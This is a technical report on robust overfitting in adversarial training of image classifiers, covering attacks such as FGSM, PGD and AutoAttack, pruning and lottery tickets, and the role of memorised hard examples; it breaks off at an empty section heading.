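# Robust overfitting in adversarial training, and whether pruning or sparsity reduces it

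## What is adversarial training, and what does pruning a network mean?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify images correctly even when someone has altered them slightly to provoke a mistake. A neural network computes its answer through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels as a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Adversarial training uses the same procedure but feeds the network altered images. It has held up fairly well under close testing, while many other defences have failed. However, it is prone to robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack on new images often falls late in training while resistance on the training images keeps rising. Pruning removes most of a network's weights.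 Engineers developed it to reduce the memory and computation that networks need, and some researchers now propose it as a remedy for robust overfitting.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it is almost identical to one the network gets right. The standard illustration, reprinted in reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They moved the colour values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on the scale used by their classifier, GoogLeNet. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon.

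The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the signs of the gradient, moving each value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Their explanation of why it works depends mostly on the number of inputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the sum can change a lot even though no input moves by more than ε.

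Training on images with random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training, because random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation mostly cancels itself out. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured 10.6% accuracy under FGSM for a network with ordinary training. With random noise added during training, accuracy was between about 10% and 14%, depending on the noise. Training on FGSM examples raised it to 82.1%.

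An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a gibbon, so any claim of robustness needs a perturbation budget, ε, and a way of measuring the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 128/255 under ℓ2 for small photographs. The larger number does not mean a more generous budget, because an attacker limited to 128/255 under ℓ2 can move one colour value by half its range, but can move all 3,072 values by only a little over 2/255 each.

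### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a change from the set S of changes within the budget. L is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image x + δ. The maximum over δ is the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, and the attacker tries to find that change. 𝔼 is the average of this worst loss over images from the distribution 𝒟 (in practice, over the training set). Training is the outer minimization, the search for weights θ that make this average as low as possible. A low enough value would protect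 against every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from a random change within the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\big)$$

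where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the permitted set. Take ε = 8 and α = 2, both in units of 1/255, and three colour values whose current changes are +7, −3 and −8. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the image as it now stands, changes included. Say this gives 0.4, −0.02 and 0.9. Only the signs count, so the changes move by +2, −2 and +2, to +9, −5 and −6. The +9 exceeds the budget, and projection pulls it back to +8. The other two stay where they are, and the next step computes a fresh gradient at the newly altered image. (A further clip keeps the colour values themselves between 0 and 255. Under ℓ2, projection instead shrinks the whole change in proportion until its length fits the budget.)

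The algorithm needs to compute the gradient at the current perturbed image in each step. If it used the original image instead, the gradient would be the same every time, and ten steps would achieve little more than one long FGSM step. Rice and colleagues write the formula with the gradient at the original image, which is presumably a slip of notation.

After the attack, training updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training images. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, a weight update using the gradient at the exact worst case also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds, since neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss under attack fall steadily. The attack adds computing time, because ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations on the images before each weight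 update.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Mądry and colleagues tested one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. An attack may miss a change that would fool the network, so each score under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and a weak attack overestimates that accuracy.

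Some defences make the search fail without making the network any safer. This is usually called gradient masking. The network's gradients no longer point towards damaging changes, even though such changes exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They found no sign of the problem in Mądry's adversarial training. Their warning signs include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and an attack without access to gradients that beats one with access. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a defence is free of gradient masking, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022).

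PGD can fail for numerical reasons even without deliberate masking. If a network assigns almost all its confidence to the correct class, the gradient of the standard loss, cross-entropy, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a model with 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images that kept 79.67% under a strengthened PGD attack on cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when the same method attacked a loss that ignores the overall scale of the network's outputs.

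Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one for each of those losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the measured accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but its accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack alone and 18.50% under all four attacks.

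Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The drops were smaller for plain adversarial training, from 47.04% to 44.04% for a model by Mądry's group and from 58% to 53.42% for one by Rice's group. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it.

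### Data, training runs and accuracy measures

Researchers divide their images into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final measurement. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of pruning in adversarial training, set aside a tenth of the training images for validation. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy, which should be measured on the validation set, and the final checkpoint is the one saved at the end of training.

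The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Under stepwise decay, it stays constant for many epochs and then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting with a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

Six names recur in the experiments, three of them datasets and three architectures:

- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so blind guessing scores 10%.
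- CIFAR-100 has the same format with a hundred classes, and guessing scores 1%.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.
- ResNet-18 is a network of 18 layers with shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output.
- VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers without shortcuts.
- WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters in each layer; Rice and colleagues used one with 28 layers and ten times the base width.

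Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack alters them. Some papers, including Rice and colleagues', give error rates instead. This report converts those to accuracies throughout, so a robust error of 43.2% becomes a robust accuracy of 56.8%.

The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. A network with 80% robust accuracy in training and 45% on the test set has a gap of 35 points. The gap would shrink to 20 points if test accuracy rose to 60%, but also if training accuracy fell to 65% and test accuracy stayed the same.

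### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Resisting attacks seems to take a larger network than recognising unaltered images does. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. This is a reason to doubt that removing weights would help a robust network. The reason to try it anyway is that most weights turn out to be unnecessary in networks trained the ordinary way.

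Sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are held at zero; at 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. The mask m is a list with a one for each weight that remains and a zero for each weight that doesn't. Multiplying the weights θ by the mask entry by entry gives the sparse network, written f(x; m ⊙ θ) for an input x.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that a connection with a weight near zero contributes little. Applied to the five weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.01 at 40% sparsity, it removes −0.05 and 0.01 and leaves the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Weights can be ranked within each layer or globally, across the whole network. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) studies the global form. Size is a rough guide to importance, however. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a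 small weight can become important once others have been removed, and by then a fixed mask has already excluded it.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, then repeatedly removed the weights below a threshold and retrained the rest. This cut VGG-16 from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, a sparsity of about 92.5%, while its accuracy on ImageNet went from 68.50% to 68.66%. Without retraining, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when about a third of its connections were left, compared with about a tenth with retraining. A few pruned versions slightly outperformed the original, which Han and colleagues attributed to reduced overfitting.

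The pruning described so far is unstructured, meaning it removes individual weights anywhere in the network, so the layers keep their shape but contain many zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels, which leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Unstructured pruning allows more choice over which weights to keep, but it saves computing time only if the software and hardware can skip the zeros.

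Pruning after training requires training the full network first. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the full network, pruned the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, usually over several rounds that each removed about a fifth of the weights left. (They use "sparsity" for the share of weights that remain, whereas here it means the share removed.) The search takes a lot of compute, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency, scale and the lack of an agreed experimental set-up among the open problems.

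The starting values matter as well as the mask. On MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss about 2.5 times faster than the same mask with new random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. Frankle and Carbin also found that nearly all their MNIST networks, pruned or not, had reached 100% accuracy on the training set by the end of the run, yet the tickets scored up to 0.35 percentage points higher on the test set. The tickets therefore had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, with no loss of fit to the training images. The gain was small, though, and was measured on an easy dataset without any adversarial attack.

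## What is robust overfitting, and how large is it?

Frankle and Carbin's MNIST networks fitted their training images perfectly and still classified new ones well. This is typical of ordinary training. A large network can memorise its whole training set, usually without losing test accuracy, and by 2020 it was common practice to train for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, continuing past a certain point lowers accuracy on test images under attack, a problem they named robust overfitting.

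A simple measure of robust overfitting is the late drop, which is the best checkpoint's robust test accuracy minus the final checkpoint's, in percentage points.

### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

In their main example, Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a WideResNet for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Training looks normal for the first 100 epochs. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test images jumps to 56.8%, its highest value in the run. It then declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, a drop of 8.2 points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the model correctly classifies about 820 fewer of them under attack at the end of training than at the peak.

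Meanwhile, the training loss under the same attack keeps falling, so someone who watched only that loss would conclude that the second half of the run had made the network more robust.

Standard accuracy doesn't reveal the overfitting either, since it was 86.1% at the best checkpoint and 86.6% at the end. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ResNet-18 models to examine the test images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under twenty-step PGD but the final checkpoint did not. The final checkpoint still classified more than 95% of these images correctly when they were not attacked.

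The late drop is slightly overstated. Rice and colleagues took the highest single reading of the run as "best" and an average of five epochs as "final", so random fluctuation alone would produce a drop. On CIFAR-10 the final readings had a standard deviation of only 0.41 points, compared with a drop of 8.2 points, but the bias matters more in noisier runs. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training data, they measured a difference of 6.9 points and attributed most of it to fluctuation. They also chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates that figure, although choosing it on 1,000 held-out images instead lowered the result by only 0.2 points in a run with a smaller network.

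### Other datasets and budgets

Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped late in training on all four datasets they tried and under both norms. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Late drop (points) | Standard accuracy, best → final |
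|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
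| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 (uncertain) | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the architecture varies: a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a variant of ResNet-18 for the rest. The networks also start from different levels of robust accuracy. The drop of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the 8.2 points on CIFAR-10, but it is nearly a quarter of the network's peak robust accuracy, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10.

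On the three smaller datasets, the drop is larger under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but the norms themselves may not be the cause. The ℓ2 budget is easier to defend against, as the higher accuracies show, and the late drop seems to grow with the difficulty of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 training runs with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and reports more severe robust overfitting at the larger budgets and a much weaker effect at 2/255.

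On SVHN, robust test accuracy began to fall before the first cut in the learning rate. Under ℓ2 perturbations, it was already falling after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues had started this run at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and they suspected that this initial rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to occur. Smoother learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10 didn't eliminate robust overfitting.

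The ImageNet drops are by far the largest, and also the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two publicly released models instead of starting from scratch. The ℓ2 model had already been trained for at least 110 epochs. They could find no training logs for the ℓ∞ model, so we can't tell from their paper how long it was trained in total. Its robust accuracy first rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell to 14.5%. That final figure is rough, because the readings over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 8.87 points. Standard accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points for one model and 23.1 for the other. The networks were therefore getting worse at recognising images in general, which makes them a less clean example of robust overfitting than the CIFAR-10 run.

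The size of the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet is also unclear. The paper's tables give 76/255, its main text gives 128/255, and its appendix describes an attack within a radius of 3. Since 3 equals 765/255, the tables may be missing the last digit of 765.

### TRADES and the choice of checkpoint

Robust overfitting distorted comparisons between training methods before it had a name. TRADES, published in 2019, replaces the loss used in PGD training with the sum of the ordinary loss on unaltered images and a penalty for changes in the network's outputs under attack. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 appeared to be a substantial improvement over plain PGD training.

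Rice and colleagues trained with the public TRADES code for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end, a drop of 6.5 points. (One of their tables gives 55.0% for the best checkpoint, a drop of 5.6 points. The difference seems to come from the attack, since their own version of PGD was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code.) The published TRADES code uses a shorter schedule, which cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues extended that schedule to 100 epochs, the checkpoint right after the cut was the best, so the reported TRADES result came from near the peak of robust accuracy.

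Rice and colleagues then selected the best checkpoint from plain PGD training as well. With the same architecture and the same twenty-step attack, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the figure reported for TRADES. At the end of training, the PGD model reached only 48.6% under their own attack. Comparing TRADES at its peak with PGD training at its end would show an advantage of about eight points for TRADES, almost all of it due to the choice of checkpoint.

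In their abstract, Rice and colleagues extend this conclusion to "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. That claim is broad, since TRADES is the only alternative they compare in this detail. The warning still applies widely, including to pruning. If a sparse network and a dense one reach the same peak robustness and only the dense one then declines, comparing final checkpoints would make pruning appear to improve robustness, even though stopping the dense network earlier would have achieved the same result.

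Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with two architectures on two schedules, and robust accuracy fell in three of the four combinations. It showed no visible decline when the smaller network, a ResNet-18 variant, was trained on the short TRADES schedule. They attribute this to the schedule, which in effect stops training early, and to the network's limited capacity. The same network did overfit on the longer schedule.

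### Ordinary training and catastrophic overfitting

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) compared ordinary training, PGD training and single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant. The results first appeared in a 2024 conference paper. With ordinary training, standard accuracy fell by 0.14 points between the best checkpoint and the last, from 95.30% to 95.16%. With PGD training, accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell by 7.17 points between the best checkpoint and the last, from 52.33% to 45.16%. Ordinary training did overfit in the looser sense that training accuracy ended about five points above test accuracy, but that gap opened because training accuracy rose while test accuracy barely changed.

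In the single-step runs, accuracy under PGD at the end of training was 0.00%. This is catastrophic overfitting, a separate problem from robust overfitting despite the similar name. Single-step training replaces PGD with FGSM to save computing time, and it can work well for many epochs before robustness suddenly collapses. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes one such collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

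Before the collapse, FGSM and PGD moved the images in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 between them (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions). Afterwards the cosine was 0.00. The network had become resistant to the one-step attack, FGSM, in a way that left it vulnerable to the many-step attack, PGD. This is called gradient masking, and here it arises by accident during training.

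Catastrophic overfitting comes from a weak training attack and can be remedied with a stronger one, but that doesn't help with robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting the training attack on its training images, while the same attack succeeds more often on new images. Rice and colleagues describe a way to tell the two apart by running a stronger attack, such as PGD, on the training images. This reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images outside the training set.

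A network can also avoid collapse and still lose robust accuracy slowly. In Rice and colleagues' FGSM runs, training with a step size of 10/255 eventually collapsed. Training with a step size of 7/255 did not, but robust accuracy still declined slowly from 46.3% to 40.2%, a late drop of 6.1 points. A run of only 50 epochs in which the learning rate rose and then fell could avoid this decline too, but the decline returned when such a run lasted too long.

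### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The late drop is still easy to reproduce with the standard recipe. It also appears under AutoAttack, so it isn't specific to PGD. Lin measured AutoAttack drops of 5.32 points on CIFAR-10, 5.38 on CIFAR-100 and 6.94 on SVHN, each averaged over three runs. On SVHN, the drop under PGD was smaller, at 5.18 points.

The size of robust overfitting depends considerably on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW takes relatively smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix and adjusts it so that it has about the same strength in every direction. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a PreActResNet-18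 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each optimiser. The table compares their results for ℓ∞ training with Lin's and with those of ReBAT, a training method that other researchers developed to counter robust overfitting. The ReBAT figures come from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025).

| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Attack in the test | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late drop (points) |
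|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Lin) | PGD, 20 steps | 52.33 | 45.16 | 7.17 |
| PGD training (Lin) | AutoAttack | 48.02 | 42.70 | 5.32 |
| SGD (Yan and colleagues) | ℓ∞ attack | 45.81 | 41.73 | 4.08 |
| AdamW (Yan and colleagues) | ℓ∞ attack | 39.64 | 38.63 | 1.01 |
| Muon (Yan and colleagues) | ℓ∞ attack | 43.86 | 43.68 | 0.18 |
| ReBAT | PGD, 20 steps | 55.77 | 56.03 | −0.26 |
| ReBAT | AutoAttack | 50.72 | 50.70 | 0.02 |

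AdamW's drop was small, but its best checkpoint was less robust than SGD's final one. Muon's final checkpoint was almost two points more robust than SGD's, but its best checkpoint was about two points less robust, so its advantage disappears if training can be stopped early. Muon also did not eliminate the decline in every setting. When Yan and colleagues trained against a mixture of ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the changes), accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell by 1.09 points with Muon, 4.05 with AdamW and 5.07 with SGD. They report one figure per setting, without a spread across runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

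With SGD, training against ℓ1 attacks alone produced no late drop in accuracy under the ℓ1 attack, which was 53.05% at the chosen checkpoint and 53.20% at the end. But Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy under the ℓ1 attack may have peaked in another epoch and then dropped, which these two figures would not show.

ReBAT had both a high peak and a negligible late drop, a combination that neither AdamW nor Muon achieved here. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the best and final checkpoints of BETA-AT also performed about equally well. In BETA-AT, the attacker and the network optimize different objectives instead of raising and lowering the same loss. Plain adversarial training in the same experiments peaked after the first learning-rate cut and then declined. Robust overfitting is therefore common under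 the usual recipe, but it is not an unavoidable result of training on attacked images.

Nearly all these measurements come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The size of the late drop is less clear in vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Transformers seem less prone to catastrophic overfitting than convolutional networks. Lin trained a small vision transformer with plain FGSM at budgets of 8/255 and 12/255 without a collapse, whereas a PreActResNet-18 lost all its robustness at both. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, also finds fewer signs of catastrophic overfitting in transformers than in ResNets.

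That is weak evidence about robust overfitting, partly because transformers are hard to train adversarially on small datasets. At 8/255, Lin's transformer reached only 39.3% standard accuracy and 25.7% under PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes a transformer that, trained adversarially from scratch on CIFAR-10, had only 26% accuracy on its own training images after 40 epochs, so it had hardly begun to fit them, let alone overfit.

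Two broader studies include transformers but address different questions. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models across ten architectures, five of them transformers, and found that adversarial training left a larger gap between training and test performance than methods that train on random perturbations. A large gap doesn't establish a late drop, because the gap can also grow while test accuracy stays flat. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically when a transformer can overfit its training data and remain robust on new data. This requires enough training examples, a strong enough signal relative to the noise in them, and a limited perturbation budget. The budget must be limited because no classifier can be robust once the permitted change is larger than the signal that separates the classes.

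## Does memorising particular training examples cause it?

What a network learns during robust overfitting helps only with the images it trains on. One explanation is that the network has already learned the patterns that new images share and is now memorising the remaining training images one at a time. Memorising an image here means classifying it correctly only because it was in the training set. Memorisation is mostly harmless in ordinary training, but several groups argue that it reduces robustness in adversarial training. They disagree about whether the damage comes from images that are hard to learn or from images that have become easy.

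### Can a network memorise attacked images?

A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and then with random ones. Both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set with true labels, but only TRADES did so with random labels, where PGD training failed to converge.

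The network was the same in both cases, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. When the weights move slightly, the attack changes too, and the gradient of the loss on attacked images can shift by up to 2εK more than the gradient on unaltered images (K measures how fast the gradient varies with the image). TRADES avoids this instability by fitting the unaltered images first. When Dong and colleagues started PGD training on unaltered images and gradually moved the emphasis to attacked ones, it also fitted the random labels.

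A large network can therefore memorise attacked images, but this doesn't establish that it does so when the labels are true, or that robustness suffers. Dong and colleagues came closer by randomising only part of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy widened steadily with the share of random labels, until training stopped converging. This is a real intervention, but it shows an effect only on the gap, which can widen without any late drop in test accuracy.

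### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

A one-hot label assigns probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others, so training on it pushes the network towards complete certainty. Dong and colleagues argue that certainty is the wrong target for some attacked images. A photograph of a cat that looks like a dog lies close to the border between the two classes, and the worst permitted change moves it closer or across, so a sensible classifier should make a less confident prediction. The one-hot label is therefore "noisy" for the attacked image, even though it is correct for the photograph, and the network can fit it only by memorising.

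They offer two observations in support. First, robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where the label should still fit the perturbed image. This is consistent with the label-noise account, but also with almost any explanation in which stronger attacks worsen overfitting. Second, they trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by loss under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order), so which images are difficult depends largely on the dataset rather than the particular training run. Neither observation establishes that fitting the difficult images causes the late drop in robust accuracy.

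Their remedy, temporal ensembling, is better evidence because it changes the training. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image (0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the newest prediction) and penalises the network when its prediction on the attacked image differs from that average. If the predictions for an image have been uncertain for many epochs, the penalty discourages the network from suddenly becoming confident. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the late drop in accuracy under ten-step PGD shrank from 7.72 points to 0.96, and the best checkpoint's accuracy rose from 52.64% to 55.79%. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.84% to 49.62%.

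Ordinary label smoothing, which takes the same small amount of probability from every correct label, reduced the late drop only to 4.80 points. Restraining confidence clearly helps, and a restraint that depends on the image's history helps more. But the penalty also applies to images whose labels are not in doubt, and averaging over epochs steadies training in other ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence that overconfidence is linked to robust overfitting than that label noise is the reason.

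### Why an attack makes hard images harder

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against hard examples in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They mostly measure an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies it during training, so a hard example is one the network learned late or never.

Their first piece of theory is a linear classifier with two classes. Take two images that it classifies correctly, a hard one at distance d₁ from the decision boundary and an easy one at a larger distance d₂. How strongly an image pulls on the weights depends on the size of its loss gradient, which in this model is proportional to σ(−d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An attack with budget ε moves each image towards the boundary, which turns d into d − ε. If all images have about the same norm, the difference in pull between the hard and the easy image is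 proportional to

$$D(\varepsilon) = \sigma(\varepsilon - d_1) - \sigma(\varepsilon - d_2).$$

The theorem is that D(ε) is larger than D(0) whenever 0 < ε < (d₁ + d₂)/2. Suppose d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 4. Without an attack, the pulls are 0.27 and 0.02, a difference of 0.25. An attack with ε = 1 raises them to 0.50 and 0.05, a difference of 0.45. The hard image's pull rises far more because σ is steep near the boundary and almost flat far from it. In this example, the difference grows until ε = 2.5 and then shrinks.

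Real networks behave much as the linear model predicts. Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255 and measured the average distance between the network's output and the one-hot label, which approximates the size of the gradient. This distance grew considerably with the budget for the 10,000 hardest images but hardly changed for the 10,000 easiest. Hard images therefore produce much larger gradients in adversarial training. The theorem doesn't address whether the network memorises them as a result.

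Lee and colleagues study the effect of memorisation in another model, which has m normal and n hard training examples. The normal examples carry a robust feature, which the attack can't reverse. The hard examples lack this feature and instead carry a "memorisation feature", which holds up under attack during training but not on new data. Adversarial training gives the two features weights in the ratio m to n. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are about 0.97 and 0.24 after scaling the weight vector to length 1. They prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on new examples of both kinds.

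The proof relies heavily on its assumption about the memorisation feature, which already includes the idea that the classifier learns nothing robust from hard examples. The result for normal examples also depends on the assumption that b, the constant the classifier adds to its weighted sum, is fixed and nonzero. If b were zero, shrinking the weight on the robust feature would not change the sign of the sum, and accuracy on normal examples would stay the same however many hard examples the training set contained. The model shows how memorisation could reduce robustness, but experiments are needed to show that it does so in practice.

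### Hard examples in the learning curves

Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images through 200 epochs of PGD training. The network had fitted the easy images before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and its accuracy on them hardly changed afterwards. Right after the cut, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and fall rapidly on the test set. Both changes were larger at larger perturbation budgets.

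The timing is suggestive, but the learning rate is cut at the same moment, and that cut could cause both changes separately.

Another test compares networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set and was 0% when they were left out. By contrast, the network classified many of the 5,000 easiest images correctly under attack without having trained on them. The result for the hard images fits the definition of memorisation exactly, but choosing the hardest images makes that result more likely. An image counts as hard because networks keep getting it wrong, so a network that hasn't trained on it will probably get it wrong too.

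Training on only the hardest images taught a network to recognise unaltered photographs, but not to withstand adversarial attacks. With ordinary training, the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% standard accuracy, nearly the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. With PGD training at 8/255, the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the easiest gave 39.56%.

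### Removing hard examples

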